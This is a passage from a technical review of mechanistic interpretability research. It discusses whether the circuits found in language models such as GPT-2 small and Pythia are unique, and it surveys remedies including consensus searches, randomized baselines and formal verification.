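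The value 2sB/δ is rounded up. A stronger version of the condition guarantees that the two circuits also share few components. If the model's preference for its answer is large enough, small differences in the outputs don't change its predictions.

The argument makes non-uniqueness plausible but proves less about GPT-2 small than it might seem to. The proof counts 12 heads and one MLP in each of 12 layers, so E is 156. Even if no component could change an output by more than the tolerance δ, the condition would fail beyond about 20 outputs, or about 20 prompts with one output each. Counting the model's 32,491 finer edges would allow more outputs, but tracking the whole vocabulary would make the condition much harder to meet.

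The counting step shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, not that either agrees with the model. To show agreement with the model, the proof separately assumes that removing the other components changes the outputs very little. Researchers need to test that assumption for a real circuit.

### Are the rivals different mechanisms?

Two circuits that share few edges might still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other text, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control set sampled according to natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

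The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands, so the differences are weak evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands had little effect on the computation. Repeated runs on the same band also found different circuits, again with no sign that they functioned differently.

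The researchers call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and using a memorized answer. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests found differences in both structure and function. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results like those for copying.

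The negative result has limits. The transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The study also didn't separate token positions or the features inside a component, so it could have missed a difference at either level.

Mahale came to nearly the opposite conclusion about IOI in GPT-2 small. He varied the search objective, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt set and the random seed, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. These included 3,218 distinct circuits, and the median pair shared 4% of their edges.

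To find out whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale recorded which prompts each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average. Some agreement is inevitable, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated and can't be different descriptions of one mechanism.

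Many of these circuits barely perform the task. A third of them had only ten edges, and accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as circuits got larger. Two circuits that are close to guessing will have a kappa near 0, but that isn't evidence of whether two good circuits work in the same way.

The larger circuits are a better test, and their kappa was also below 0.05. If two circuits each get 95% of prompts right and their errors are unrelated, they should agree about 90.5% of the time. The highest agreement Mahale found was 92%. So even accurate circuits mostly fail on different prompts, as do the 26-head circuit and the full model. Those failures could come from different mechanisms, or from each knockout disturbing the same mechanism differently.

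Mahale mainly wanted to know whether a company could use such circuits to document how its AI system works, as EU law requires for high-risk systems. He wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior occurs and how widely it is spread. Two circuits gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) pointed to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) pointed to late layers.

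Much of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the statements about layers differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore find some real structure, but an analyst's choices can still change the basic description. Standardizing one choice isn't enough, since fixing the evaluation metric, which had the largest effect on the statements, only reduced the original disagreement rate from 73.2% to 59.4%.

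The two studies don't contradict each other as directly as their conclusions suggest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the search method fixed and tested whether working circuits also worked on other inputs. Mahale varied the method, included circuits that did little better than chance, and tested whether the circuits made the same mistakes. The studies also used different tasks and models. Testing whether Mahale's most accurate circuits transfer to other inputs, or comparing the logit differences of the copying circuits prompt by prompt, would make the results easier to compare.

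Chen, Jin and colleagues take a third view. They think each circuit they found is real and meaningful, but none is the only mechanism. In their view, the model computes its answer in a dense, partly redundant way, and each sparse circuit is one of many versions that would work. They distinguish this redundancy from backup heads, which mostly become important after a knockout, because they believe the rival circuits are already active in the normal model.

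Their experiments don't establish that last claim, because running a circuit alone doesn't show how much it contributes when the rest of the model is active. A dense mechanism fits the results better than several independent ones, since a mechanism made of many small contributions would have many subsets that get the right answer. In that case, each circuit would be a small part of the same explanation rather than a competing one.

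### Proposed remedies

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends testing the exact edges that a search selects. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. The extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Testing exact edges shows that there are several candidate circuits, but not which one the model uses. The two IOI circuits that share 96 edges, for example, had both already passed such a test.

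Another recommendation is to run a search several times and keep only the edges that appear in most runs. This takes more computing time but removes edges that appear in a single run by chance. For the copying task, the shared core worked almost as well as the full circuits.

How often an edge recurs can still be misleading. If a search on the OR network keeps A in half of its runs and B in the other half, neither appears in a majority, although the network uses both. An edge can also recur because it suits the knockout and the scoring rule. The edges in the three-edge circuit survived all 20 runs, but the circuit may work by counting names, which doesn't seem to be how GPT-2 small solves the task. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search with different knockouts as well as different seeds.

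*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reporting every explanation that fits the evidence equally well. It also recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomized weights. If a method finds equally good circuits in those networks, its success on the trained model is weak evidence for the circuit it finds there. With twenty randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05, but each network needs its own search. This check helps rule out circuits that reflect only the method or the architecture, but it doesn't help choose between two circuits that both depend on what the model learned.

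#### Proofs instead of samples

All of these remedies test a circuit on a limited number of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use neural network verifiers, programs that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs. If f_G is the network and f_C is the circuit with everything else held at fixed values, the first guarantee is

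‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs

Another guarantee, on the replacement values, requires the circuit to stay within δ of the network for every combination of values that the missing parts can take on inputs from a given region. This addresses the worry that a circuit passes only because of one convenient choice of average or corrupted prompt.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is the XOR of the six components' values, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0, so the output is x₂.

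| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The second row shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which gives the right output by itself.

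Stronger guarantees require more checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. For a graph with 32,491 edges, like GPT-2 small's, that is roughly 15 checks. Guaranteeing a locally minimal circuit can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the size, or about a billion for the same graph. Each check is a proof about a whole region of inputs, which can take a lot of computation.

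Hadad and colleagues tested the method on standard vision models from verification research. They report that it certified circuits as robust, while extremely small input changes could break circuits found by sampling. The method would need adapting for IOI. A slightly changed image is still an image, but most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, and the guarantee wouldn't automatically cover a change from "Mary" to "Alice".

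Proof also doesn't rule out other circuits. In the XOR example, v₁ alone computes exactly the same function as v₂ and v₄ together, and the two circuits have no components in common. Choosing the smallest circuit selects v₁, but in the OR network A and B would still be tied.
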